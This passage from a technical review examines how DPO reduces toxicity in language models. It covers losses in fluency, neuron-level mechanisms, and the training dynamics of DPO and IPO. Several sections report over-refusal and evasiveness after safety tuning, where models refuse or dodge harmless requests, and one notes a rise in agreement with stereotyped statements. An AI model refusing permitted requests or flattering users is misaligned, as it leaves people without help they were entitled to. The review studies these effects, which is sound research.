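They also gave BLOOM 7.1B three multiple-choice tests in four languages, and no score changed by more than 0.7 points. Two of the tests were too hard for the model to be informative. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, it scored 27% to 29%, where guessing gives 25%. HellaSwag is more useful here because the model has to pick the sensible ending to a short passage. BLOOM went from 47.37 to 47.30 in Vietnamese and from 50.17 to 50.77 in Chinese, so it could still recognise a coherent continuation about as well as before, though the test doesn't measure whether it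 still wrote coherent text.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024; later published at EMNLP 2025) reports the largest loss of fluency. The researchers trained GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B on the same pairs, and scored continuations of the challenge prompts with Detoxify. Training ran for up to five epochs, ending early if validation results stopped improving. They also tuned the strength of each model's KL penalty to preserve perplexity and F1, so any damage occurred despite an effort to prevent it.

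DPO reduced toxicity by about 50% in Gemma and Llama and by about 60% in GPT-2 and Mistral. Yang and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, which makes the increases look small. Llama's rose from 1.94 to 2.69, for example, which means its perplexity more than doubled, from 7.0 to 14.7. Perplexity rose by about 72% for Gemma, 28% for Mistral and 7% for GPT-2. F1 changed by no more than 0.004 in any model.

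So the two quality measures give very different results for Llama. A doubling of perplexity means that the model gives the correct next token half the probability it used to, on average, and F1 is too coarse for its stability to be very reassuring. However, human raters in the 2021 study by Welbl and colleagues noticed little difference in text from models whose perplexity had worsened. Human ratings of the tuned Llama's longer outputs would help to settle whether its writing has become noticeably worse.

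Llama may have lost more fluency because GPT-2 wrote the preferred responses. They suit GPT-2, but training Llama on them may pull it towards a much weaker model's style, which it would otherwise be unlikely to produce. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, but a researcher could do so by having each model write its own preferred responses. Yang and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times that of Lee and colleagues, which may have contributed to the loss.

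The perplexities aren't comparable between models, because each model divides text into tokens differently. Gemma's starting value of about 100 is also suspiciously high for a model so much newer than GPT-2. GPT-2's perplexity and F1 before and after DPO match those of Lee and colleagues to the published precision, so the two studies seem to describe the same tuned model or a very similar one. Perspective measured a 54% reduction in toxicity and Detoxify measured 61%, so the choice of classifier alone may shift the result by several points.

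### When DPO barely reduces toxicity

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, found that plain DPO barely reduced toxicity in two of their three set-ups. They took prompts with toxicity scores above 0.3 from RealToxicityPrompts and generated two continuations of each with GPT-neo 2.7B, an open model from 2021. They used a hate-speech classifier to choose the preferred continuation. With 8,000 or 9,000 of these pairs, toxicity stayed close to that of the untuned model across six values of β from 0.05 to 0.5. With 10,000 pairs, DPO reduced toxicity much more.

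Too much similarity between the responses in each pair is a more likely explanation than a shortage of data. Both responses were ordinary samples from one model after the same prompt, so many pairs probably contained two abusive responses or two harmless ones. In the GPT-2 experiment, the rejected text was deliberately toxic. Too little data can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues halved toxicity with about 6,000 pairs.

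DPO uses only the ranking of the two responses, so it treats a pair with toxicity scores of 0.90 and 0.05 the same as a pair with 0.03 and 0.02. In the second case, the classifier's ranking is little better than chance, and the model learns from accidental differences in wording.

Amini and colleagues addressed this by adding an offset to the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × margin − Δ)

Δ = log(difference between the two scores)

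At the start of training the margin is 0, so plain DPO gives every pair a weight of σ(0) = 0.5. With the offset, the weight is σ(Δ), which equals d / (1 + d) for a score difference of d. If scores run from 0 to 1, the pair with 0.90 and 0.05 gets a weight of 0.85 / 1.85, or about 0.46. The pair with 0.03 and 0.02 gets 0.01 / 1.01, or about 0.01, so the clear-cut pair counts about 46 times as much as the near-tie.

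This version cut toxicity almost in half with the same 8,000 or 9,000 pairs that had little effect under plain DPO. The model was also the same, so the comparison is good evidence that plain DPO failed because of how it weighted the pairs. The exact threshold is less certain, because it would be strange for DPO to fail with 9,000 pairs and do well with 10,000, and the evaluation used only 256 prompts.

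The researchers measured KL divergence but not perplexity or coherence, so the effect on the quality of the text is unknown. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a model can diverge far from the original with little improvement in reward. When the researchers trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews, increasing the dataset from 7,500 to 10,000 pairs raised DPO's average reward from 0.83 to 0.86, while KL divergence rose from 4.13 to 32.32.

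General-purpose preference data can also leave toxicity nearly unchanged. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained Pythia models of five sizes on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They measured toxicity by scoring the most toxic of five continuations for each challenge prompt and averaging those scores. DPO reduced this average by about 31% in the three smallest models (70 to 410 million parameters) and by 18% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.506 to 0.497 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that the small models improved mainly because overfitting made them closely imitate the training dialogues.

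DPO still did better than the alternatives tested. In the largest model, supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset raised worst-case toxicity to 0.541, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.597.

The weak result makes sense because the labels don't separate harmlessness from helpfulness, many pairs may contain no abusive reply, and the dialogues look very different from the half-sentences in the toxicity test. Although DPO hardly changed the largest model's toxic language, it raised the model's rate of agreement with stereotyped statements about demographic groups from 0.375 to 0.801, perhaps because the helpfulness data taught it to agree with users.

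The table summarizes these runs. Toxicity is an average over continuations, except for Pythia, where it is the average of the worst scores. All corpus perplexities are for WikiText-2. Because the tests and classifiers differ, changes within a row are more meaningful than differences between rows.

| Study and model | Preference data | Run length | Toxicity before → after | Fluency before → after |
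|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: GPT-2 medium | Steered toxicity pairs | About 6,000 pairs | 0.453 → 0.208 | Corpus perplexity 21.7 → 23.3 |
| Yang and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B | Same | Up to 5 epochs, early stopping | 0.496 → 0.241 | Corpus perplexity 7.0 → 14.7 |
| Same study: Gemma 2 2B | Same | Same | 0.488 → 0.245 | Corpus perplexity 100 → 172 |
| Same study: Mistral 7B | Same | Same | 0.507 → 0.191 (0.221 in a second table) | Corpus perplexity 5.8 → 7.5 |
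| Li, Yong and Bach: mGPT 1.3B | Same | Up to 5 epochs, early stopping | 0.121 → 0.028 | Output perplexity 18.7 → 23.7 |
| Same study: BLOOM 1.7B | Same | Same | 0.122 → 0.033 | Output perplexity 18.6 → 25.4 |
| Same study: Llama 3 8B | Same | Up to 20 epochs with QLoRA, early stopping | 0.184 → 0.063 | Output perplexity 16.3 → 19.9 |
| Same study: Aya-23 8B | Same | Same | 0.150 → 0.062 | Output perplexity 15.8 → 18.3 |
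| Amini and colleagues: GPT-neo 2.7B | Classifier-ranked samples from the model itself | Datasets of 8,000 and 9,000 pairs | Almost unchanged | Not measured |
| Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju: Pythia 6.9B | Human-labelled dialogues | Recommended settings | 0.506 → 0.497 | Not measured |

### What changes inside the model

A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron has a value vector, which stays the same regardless of the text and makes certain words more likely, and an activation, a number that depends on the text so far. The layer multiplies each value vector by its activation and adds the results to the model's running internal state. Training could therefore make a model less toxic by changing the value vectors that promote toxic words or by reducing their activations.

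Lee and colleagues compared GPT-2's weights before and after DPO. Every set they compared, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. But the toxic vectors' activations on the challenge prompts fell, because the internal state that reached them had shifted and no longer matched the patterns that triggered them.

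The shift came from tiny changes in earlier layers. Somewhat surprisingly, most of the value vectors in those layers had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. This works because most neurons are inactive at any moment, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a small negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying the change in a value vector by a negative activation reverses its direction, so thousands of inactive neurons can each move the internal state a little further from the toxic region.

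Yang and colleagues tested how much of DPO's effect depends on the toxic neurons. They trained a simple classifier (a probe) to find the direction in each model's internal state that best separates toxic comments from harmless ones, then identified the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to that direction. In the untuned model, they set the activations of only those neurons to their average values after DPO (activation patching). If DPO worked mainly through toxic neurons, this should reproduce most of the reduction in toxicity.

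It reproduced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The rest apparently comes from many small shifts across the whole network that partly cancel out. In all four models, 52% to 58% of neurons moved in a direction that reduced toxicity, while the others moved in a direction that increased it. The size of a neuron's shift was almost uncorrelated with how toxic its value vector was.

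Li, Yong and Bach cut mGPT's average toxicity across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 by reducing the activations of just 36 of its 196,608 neurons. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' finding, because the interventions differed. Li, Yong and Bach chose how far to turn the neurons down, while Yang and colleagues used only the activations that DPO had produced. So Li, Yong and Bach's result doesn't show that DPO reduces toxicity by turning a few neurons down sharply.

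To explain the remaining effect, Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that had reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 (to 0.139) and Mistral (to 0.138), but slightly less in Llama (to 0.278) and Gemma (to 0.260).

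This test is partly circular because the researchers selected neurons whose shifts reduced the toxic signal, so copying those shifts was likely to reduce toxicity. The small share due to toxic neurons is more informative. The patched models also had less word overlap with the reference text, with F1 falling from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2, whereas DPO left it unchanged. Some of the shifts in the other half of the network, which raise toxicity slightly, may help keep ordinary text intact.

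The researchers then tried to get the same effect without DPO training. They took the 55% of neurons in each group that aligned best with the probe and changed their activations by 1%, reducing activity that pointed towards toxicity and increasing activity that pointed away from it. The resulting toxicity score matched DPO's in Llama (0.241) and was lower than DPO's in the other three models, most clearly in Mistral (0.125). Log perplexity changed little, including in Llama, where it was 1.96, compared with 2.69 after DPO.

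Yang and colleagues correctly conclude that editing activations outperforms DPO while preserving perplexity. But editing lowered F1 from 0.225 to 0.196 in Llama and by 5% to 9% in the other models, while DPO kept it almost constant. Editing therefore looks better on perplexity, and DPO looks better on F1. Editing is still attractive because it needs no preference pairs. A version that replaced the probe with the difference between five swearwords and five friendly words, such as "hello" and "thanks", worked nearly as well at moderate settings. Other researchers edit the weights directly.

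### Why small changes can leave the text fluent

Many tiny changes can have a large effect in one direction and little effect in others. Suppose 10,000 neurons each move the model's internal state by 0.001. These movements add up to 10 if they all point the same way, but typically to only about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1 if they point in random directions, because they mostly cancel. DPO's updates repeatedly push the model towards whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, so their effects add up along that direction while the side effects partly cancel.

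Shifting the model's internal state away from toxicity does little harm to ordinary prediction. The probability of each word depends on how well its vector matches the internal state, so the shift mainly affects words associated with abuse. These are rarely the correct next word in a Wikipedia article, so making them less likely barely raises perplexity on WikiText-2. Perplexity rises only to the extent that the shift also affects other words.

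The short training run may explain the small weight changes better than the KL term Lee and colleagues suggest, since the standard DPO loss contains no such term. Their optimiser, RMSprop, typically moves each weight by about the learning rate or less at each step. Over 1,500 steps at a learning rate of one millionth, a weight could move by only about 0.0015, even if every update pushed it in the same direction. A longer run or a higher learning rate would allow much larger changes.

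Llama's perplexity doubled even with a KL penalty, which suggests that such a penalty isn't enough to prevent a loss of fluency. The components that promote toxic text remain in the model, so later changes can reverse the reduction in toxicity.

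## Do the replies still answer the request?

Safety-directed DPO can make a model vaguer and quicker to refuse, even when a request is harmless. In the most direct experiment, DPO almost eliminated toxic replies but more than doubled the rate of evasive replies in ordinary conversation. In later experiments with preference pairs that also reward helpful answers, this side effect is often much smaller or absent, but few of them test the kinds of requests that models are most likely to refuse needlessly.

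### Refusals and evasions

If a user asks how to kill a frozen program, the replies "I'm not sure what you mean" and "I can't help with violence" are fluent and harmless but useless. The refusal would be the right answer if the user had asked how to kill a neighbour. A refusal rate therefore means little unless we know which requests were harmful.

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) distinguish harmful prompts, clearly harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that a model is likely to reject by mistake because they look risky. Researchers call such mistakes over-refusal. Evasion is harder to define. A refusal tells the user that the model won't help, while an evasive reply changes the subject or claims not to know. Evasion may be acceptable when someone is trying to provoke abuse, but it is a failure when someone asks an ordinary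 question.

A reply can also fail to refuse a harmful prompt without being harmful. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) had people examine 44 replies that didn't effectively refuse harmful prompts. Only 25 were harmful. The others were partial refusals, confused or irrelevant text, or safe attempts to redirect the user.

### Evasiveness after DPO on dialogues

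Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, measured toxicity, coherence and evasiveness together. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on part of the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, then had it write two replies to each remaining dialogue, at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5. Llama 2 Chat, a 13-billion-parameter model already tuned for conversation, picked the better reply. The researchers discarded pairs in which it labeled both replies good or both bad. They used only about a tenth of the dataset and trained small added matrices rather than all the weights.

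They tested the models on two kinds of dialogue. In the adversarial set, crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The ordinary set, Blended Skill Talk, consists of friendly conversations between two people. GPT-4 rated each reply yes or no on coherence, evasiveness and toxicity.

| Training | Adversarial: coherent | Adversarial: evasive | Adversarial: toxic | Ordinary: coherent | Ordinary: evasive |
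|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.0% | 35.1% | 4.7% | 91.3% | 9.4% |
| The same, then DPO | 91.5% | 56.0% | 0.1% | 81.5% | 23.7% |
| Fine-tuning that included toxic dialogues | 73.8% | 31.7% | 13.3% | 98.5% | 2.2% |
| The same, then DPO | 89.8% | 41.5% | 0.2% | 87.7% | 10.9% |
| The same, then adversarial DPO | 92.6% | 33.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 2.7% |

On the adversarial dialogues, plain DPO (the second row) made replies less toxic and more coherent, but also much more evasive, which is possible because an evasive reply can still be coherent.

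DPO's drawbacks are clearer in the ordinary dialogues. The fine-tuned model was toxic in only 0.2% of its replies there, so DPO had almost nothing to improve. Coherence still fell by about 10 points, and nearly a quarter of the replies became evasive.

Kim and Lee blame the preference labels, which cover many values at once. They argue that the model can't easily learn why one reply was preferred to another, so it learns to give bland replies that are rarely very wrong. They also compare DPO to a reinforcement learning agent exploring for an optimal answer, which is less convincing because standard DPO generates no text during training. A simpler possibility is that Llama 2 Chat often chose the more cautious reply, and the model learned that preference through DPO. Nobody has tested this, but it could be tested by relabelling the same pairs with a less cautious model.

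Kim and Lee also report a "KL divergence" of −2.0 on the chosen replies for the best DPO model. A true KL divergence can't be negative, so this is presumably the average change in log-probability. If so, DPO made the chosen replies less likely, and the probability must have moved to other text, which may have included the vague replies that GPT-4 marked as evasive.

### A separate penalty for toxic replies

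Kim and Lee's remedy, adversarial DPO, gives the model an example of what it should avoid. During supervised fine-tuning they added 8,000 dialogues that ended in an unsafe reply, each with a special marker before that reply. The marker became a switch: with it, the model wrote toxic replies, and without it, mostly normal ones. They could then collect three replies to each dialogue, namely the chosen reply y_w, the rejected reply y_l and a deliberately toxic reply y_t. The loss is

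loss = −log σ(β × margin + γ × toxic margin)

toxic margin = [log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_tox(y_w | x)] − [log π_θ(y_t | x) − log π_tox(y_t | x)]

Here π_tox is a frozen copy of the model with the marker switched on, and γ sets the strength of the new term. The toxic margin has the same form as the ordinary one, but the toxic reply replaces the rejected reply and π_tox replaces the reference model.

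The best run used β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. Differentiating the expression inside σ shows that each update raises the log-probability of the chosen reply with a relative strength of β + γ = 0.5, and lowers the log-probabilities of the rejected and toxic replies with strengths of 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. Two fifths of the strength used to lower log-probabilities therefore applies to text that is bad for a known reason, so the model depends less on a vague preference between two ordinary replies.

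The extra term may also weaken the training updates. Suppose the marker makes the toxic reply 6 nats more likely and the chosen reply 4 nats less likely. The toxic margin then starts at 10, so the pair's initial weight is σ(−0.2 × 10), or about 0.12, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO. Some of the benefit might therefore come from pairs losing their influence earlier, rather than from the toxic examples.

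The last two rows of the table give a fair comparison because both models started from the same fine-tuned model. Plain DPO reduced ordinary coherence from 98.5% to 87.7% and made ordinary replies about five times as likely to be evasive. Adversarial DPO left ordinary coherence at 98.0% and barely changed the rate of evasive replies. Comparing adversarial DPO with the DPO model in the second row would exaggerate its advantage, because about 6 of the 16.5 points between them in ordinary coherence come from the better starting model.

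After adversarial DPO, the model still gave toxic replies in 1.2% of the 772 adversarial test dialogues. That is about nine replies, compared with one or two after plain DPO. Kim and Lee write that all the toxicity figures fell below 1%, but this one did not. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. A companion chatbot is hardly usable if it fails to follow ordinary conversation, but a developer might accept some evasiveness in a product for children.

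Kim and Lee trained each model once, with one random seed, so the advantage of adversarial DPO comes from a single run. They also chose different settings for the two methods, with β = 0.9 and two epochs for plain DPO and four epochs for adversarial DPO, so the loss wasn't the only difference. GPT-4's labels agreed least with human labels on evasiveness, with an F1 of 0.704, compared with 0.843 for coherence. The drop in ordinary coherence under plain DPO is unlikely to be a fluke, because it was about 10 points from both starting models.

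### An experiment with little needless refusal

DPO did much better in a comparison from the student research workshop at EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an even older model than Kim and Lee's, on general instructions. They then trained it on a mixture of instruction-following preferences and pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe replies.

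They compared DPO with three alternatives. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that DPO was meant to replace. KTO learns from individual replies marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term and uses no reference model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the results. The table shows the error rates on three test sets at a temperature of 0.1.

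| Method | Complied with harmful requests | Refused ordinary harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.4%, 57.9%, 91.4% | 1.1%, 1.2%, 1.3% |
| DPO | 1.9%, 12.6%, 2.6% | 1.4%, 2.2%, 0.4% |
| PPO | 6.1%, 18.0%, 0.4% | 1.4%, 0.9%, 0.0% |
| KTO | 4.5%, 31.2%, 37.1% | 1.5%, 0.8%, 0.0% |
| ORPO | 7.4%, 39.0%, 50.1% | 1.5%, 1.2%, 0.4% |

After DPO, the model refused harmful requests far more often but refused harmless ones about as often as before. The judge counted only refusals on safety grounds, so these figures would miss evasive answers such as "I don't know". But the judge also assessed whether answers to harmless instructions were accurate and complete. The share that matched or beat a reference answer rose slightly after DPO on all three instruction sets, for example from 76.1% to 77.9% on the one closest to the training data. If DPO had made the model widely evasive,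 this share should have fallen.

The refusals also became more useful. Janiak and colleagues measured whether a model that declined a harmful request also offered guidance or an acceptable alternative. After DPO, this score rose from 0.507 to 0.900 on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. But the share of answers at least as concise as the reference fell from 66.3% to 49.0%. Agreement between the judge and the human annotators was lowest on conciseness, at 63.2%.

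Because both experiments used old models with 7 billion parameters, the age or size of the model is unlikely to explain the difference from Kim and Lee's result. The training data is a more likely explanation, because about half of it rewarded good answers to ordinary instructions, so an evasive model would have done badly on many pairs.

However, this is weak evidence about borderline requests, because the harmless prompts were ordinary ones that a model has little reason to refuse. GPT-4o-mini also agreed with the Llama judge on only 54.5% of false-refusal labels for the DPO model, although human labels fully matched the Llama judge's in a separate validation study. Results for a second model, Qwen2, are harder to interpret because its compliance rate after DPO rose from 0.4% to 42.4% on one set of harmful prompts but fell by about half or more on the other two.

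Longer or stronger training may increase false refusals, based on results with PPO. Janiak and colleagues kept the PPO model's KL divergence from the reference model below 6 because false refusals rose steeply above that value. They don't report a similar threshold for DPO.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A low rate of unsafe replies could come from good judgment or from blanket refusal. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on pairs labelled only for safety. Plain DPO reduced unsafe replies from 67.5% to 26.6%, according to one safety classifier. Their modified version of DPO reduced them to 4.5%, but a model that refused everything would probably have an even lower rate.

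*DOG-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to select DPO training data, checks for this problem with 250 safe prompts from XSTest, counting a partial refusal as half a refusal. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes XSTest and a similar test, OR-Bench, as collections of harmless prompts that sound risky. The question about killing a frozen program is of this kind. Such tests are better than ordinary prompts at detecting whether a model has learned to react to alarming words.

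Chen and colleagues offer an explanation of why safety training affects these prompts, based on supervised fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B Chat. For a harmless but risky-sounding prompt x, let

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

A small training step on harmful prompts, with learning rate η, changes m by approximately

η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

Here g_harm is the gradient from the harmful prompts, g_refuse is the gradient that would teach the model to refuse x, and g_help is the gradient that would teach it to answer x. The dot product measures how much two gradients point in the same direction. If g_harm is closer to g_refuse than to g_help, the step makes refusal more likely, even though the harmful prompts were labelled correctly.

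Chen and colleagues found this pattern in their model. The gradients from different harmful prompts were also very similar, so their effects added up, while those from harmless prompts were more scattered. The calculation describes only one small step, so it doesn't prove that a full training run will end in over-refusal. DPO could have the same problem, since it also trains the model to prefer similar refusals across many harmful prompts, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

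*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives behavioural evidence for a similar account. Models were more likely to reject a harmless query if its meaning was close to phrases they had learned to associate with refusal. Adding harmless training examples that resembled those phrases reduced over-refusal more than adding generic harmless examples did.

Zbib and colleagues ran the most informative test of DPO itself, using Arabic-capable models. They measured refusals on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. After supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals, they ran one epoch of DPO on 20,000 pairs. In half the pairs, a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer, and in the other half, a helpful answer was preferred to a needless refusal. The table gives the refusal rate on harmless prompts, then on harmful ones.

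| Model | Original | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3%, 69.9% | 18.6%, 92.4% | 13.7%, 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5%, 71.1% | 22.6%, 92.8% | 17.9%, 86.1% |
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4%, 86.2% | 16.5%, 92.3% | 16.3%, 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6%, 79.6% | 22.0%, 92.8% | 31.3%, 96.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the needless refusals in the Qwen models, and DPO, which included pairs that penalise needless refusal, removed some of them. But training on the same pairs made Llama refuse almost a third of harmless prompts. ALLaM's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by about 4 points, with almost no improvement on harmless prompts. Penalising needless refusal therefore helps some models but doesn't guarantee the right balance between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

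These are also single runs, and one comparison suggests that results can vary widely between runs. With a different set of harmless pairs, each ranking one helpful answer above another, one Llama run refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and another refused 74.8%. The training files listed the pairs in different orders, but the software reshuffled them, so the researchers can't attribute the gap to order. The automatic judge adds more uncertainty. In an audited subset, it classified 16.7% of replies to harmless prompts as refusals, while people classified 23.3% that way, a difference larger than the improvement in either Qwen model.

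### Does mixing helpful and harmless data avoid the cost?

The preferred replies have to be useful. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, note that many "harmless" replies in the Anthropic dataset decline to answer. DPO on that part of the dataset significantly reduced performance on tests of helpfulness. They found no such loss with BeaverTails, whose safe replies are more informative, although a version of Mistral 7B without instruction tuning became much more toxic. This suggests that a model can become less harmful without becoming less helpful, provided that it can already follow instructions and the preferred replies contain real answers.

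Simply combining harmless and helpful pairs is less reliable. Thakkar and colleagues scored Mistral 7B Instruct's replies to toxic prompts with a model that gives higher scores to less toxic text. DPO raised the score from 1.27 to 3.52 with harmless pairs and to 2.17 with helpful pairs, but lowered it to −0.03 with both. General knowledge barely changed. They ran each experiment with five seeds, so a single unlucky run probably isn't the cause. The pairs may have conflicted, since a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be preferred in a helpful pair but rejected in a harmless one.

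The proportions of safety and helpfulness data also matter. In *AutoMixAlign* (2025), a model that specialised in safety preferences got a perfect score on the toxicity test Toxigen but became less helpful. Training on both kinds of preference gave a good balance when the two tasks were weighted equally, while the standard mixture significantly lowered a chat-quality score. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) reports that adding safety data didn't consistently improve safety, and that general ability tended to decline as the amount grew.

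*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model, calls offline preference tuning "crucial in limiting over-refusal". Cohere found this method less efficient than supervised fine-tuning at making the model safer, so it used preference pairs to teach the safety-specialised version of the model to be helpful and supervised examples to teach it to be safe. For the preference tuning, Cohere used IPO, a close relative of DPO, after finding that the two performed similarly.

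This arrangement makes sense because safety examples tend to make needless refusals more common, and using such refusals as the rejected text can discourage them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a model from Nvidia, describes preference data of this kind, in which a safe reply is preferred to an unsafe one for harmful prompts, and a real answer is preferred to a templated refusal for safe prompts. Nvidia used these pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, so the report isn't evidence of how well they work with DPO.

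A model can learn to avoid the exact wording of templates and still decline in other ways. Stock refusals on the preferred side could be a worse problem. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) criticises existing safety pairs for reinforcing refusals that the model wouldn't naturally write and that take little account of context. It instead samples several replies from the model and builds pairs that weigh helpfulness against safety. If none of the replies is safe, the method discards the prompt. This probably keeps the preferred text natural, but it could remove the prompts on which the model most needs training.

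## Why can continued training make the text worse?

The DPO loss can keep falling while good text becomes less likely, because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model. When both responses lose probability, other text gains it, and the loss does not depend on whether that text is good. A short run at a low learning rate may end before the model has changed enough for this to matter, but the drift can build up over a longer run.

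### What the loss leaves free

Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 nats and that of the rejected response by 50. The margin is −10 − (−50) = 40, β times the margin is 4, and the loss is about 0.018, down from 0.693 at the start. The loss is now close to its minimum of zero, even though the chosen response is about 22,000 (e^10) times less likely than before.

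The same total fall in log-probability lowers each token's probability more when the response is shorter. A fall of 10 nats spread evenly over 200 tokens makes each token about 5% less likely, compared with about 39% over 20 tokens.

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so the lost probability must go to other responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which also train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It proves that under certain conditions the loss has infinitely many minima where the model gives probability to text outside the dataset. In the simplest case, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains two conflicting judgments about the first two and none about the third. If the reference model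 gives the first two equal probability, a model that gives each of them half the probability has the lowest possible loss, but so does a model that gives nearly all the probability to the third.

The theorem describes outcomes that the loss permits, but training may not reach them. To see whether it does, the researchers trained a small recurrent network on a toy task with a single preference between two sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data, while the sequences in the pair became less likely.

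The same fall occurs in language models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that two models can improve equally on the DPO objective while redistributing probability in very different ways.

### Pairs the model has already learned

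The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β × σ(−β × margin) × [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)]

where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the model's weights. The middle factor is the weight on the pair. With β = 0.1, it is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.27 at 10, 0.018 at 40 and 0.00005 at 100. It never reaches zero, so DPO has no margin at which it stops pushing the two responses apart.

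The push gets much weaker as the margin grows. If the margin grows at a rate proportional to the weight, going from 40 to 50 takes about 35 times as long as going from 0 to 10. Common optimisers partly undo this slowdown, which would otherwise make long runs fairly harmless. RMSprop, which Lee and colleagues used for GPT-2, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. When the gradients of most pairs shrink together, this division cancels much of the shrinkage, so the model's weights can keep changing until the learning rate falls.

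The bracket in the formula also affects the size of the update. Raising the log-probability of a token with probability p pushes up its logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) with a strength of 1 − p. That is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9, but 0.999 for one with a probability of 0.001. A rejected token's logit is pushed down with a strength given by the same formula. As rejected text becomes less likely, only the weight on the pair can therefore reduce the push against it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the consequence in models that process both images and text. When the rejected response was already easy to tell from the preferred one, the loss was small, but the rejected side of the gradient could remain disproportionately large and noisy.

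### When preferences are nearly certain

DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty, which should keep the model close to the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that this constraint weakens as preferences become more certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer the chosen response with probability p, the difference in reward is log(p / (1 − p)). The margin that minimises the DPO loss is this difference divided by β:

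| Share preferring the chosen response | Ideal margin at β = 0.1 | Ideal margin at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 nats | 1.1 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 99.9% | 69 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

A larger β shrinks the target as long as people sometimes disagree about which response is better. If they always agree, the ideal model gives the rejected response a probability of zero for any value of β.

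This follows mathematically from the loss, but whether it matters depends on the data. Most datasets record one judgment per pair, so the chosen response is preferred in every recorded comparison, even if a second annotator would have disagreed. In a varied dataset, similar pairs with opposite labels can still keep the margin finite. Toxicity datasets probably contain fewer of these conflicts, because few people prefer a gratuitous insult to an ordinary sentence. In the pairs that Lee and colleagues built, the steered toxic text was always the rejected response.

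IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose instead, aims for a fixed margin. In the form that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues use, the loss is

IPO loss = (β × margin − 1)²

The IPO loss is lowest when the margin equals 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. In the example with a margin of 40, the IPO loss is 9, and its gradient would reduce the margin, while DPO would keep increasing it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove performance guarantees for IPO and show that it outperforms DPO on some illustrative examples. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in their summarisation experiments that IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO at the same β.

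IPO limits how far apart the chosen and rejected responses move, but it doesn't stop both from becoming less likely. For example, if the target gap is 10 nats, the loss is zero when the chosen response's log-probability falls by 10 nats and the rejected one's falls by 20.

### Likelihood displacement

The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall during training even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the text that gains probability is as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if it is much worse.

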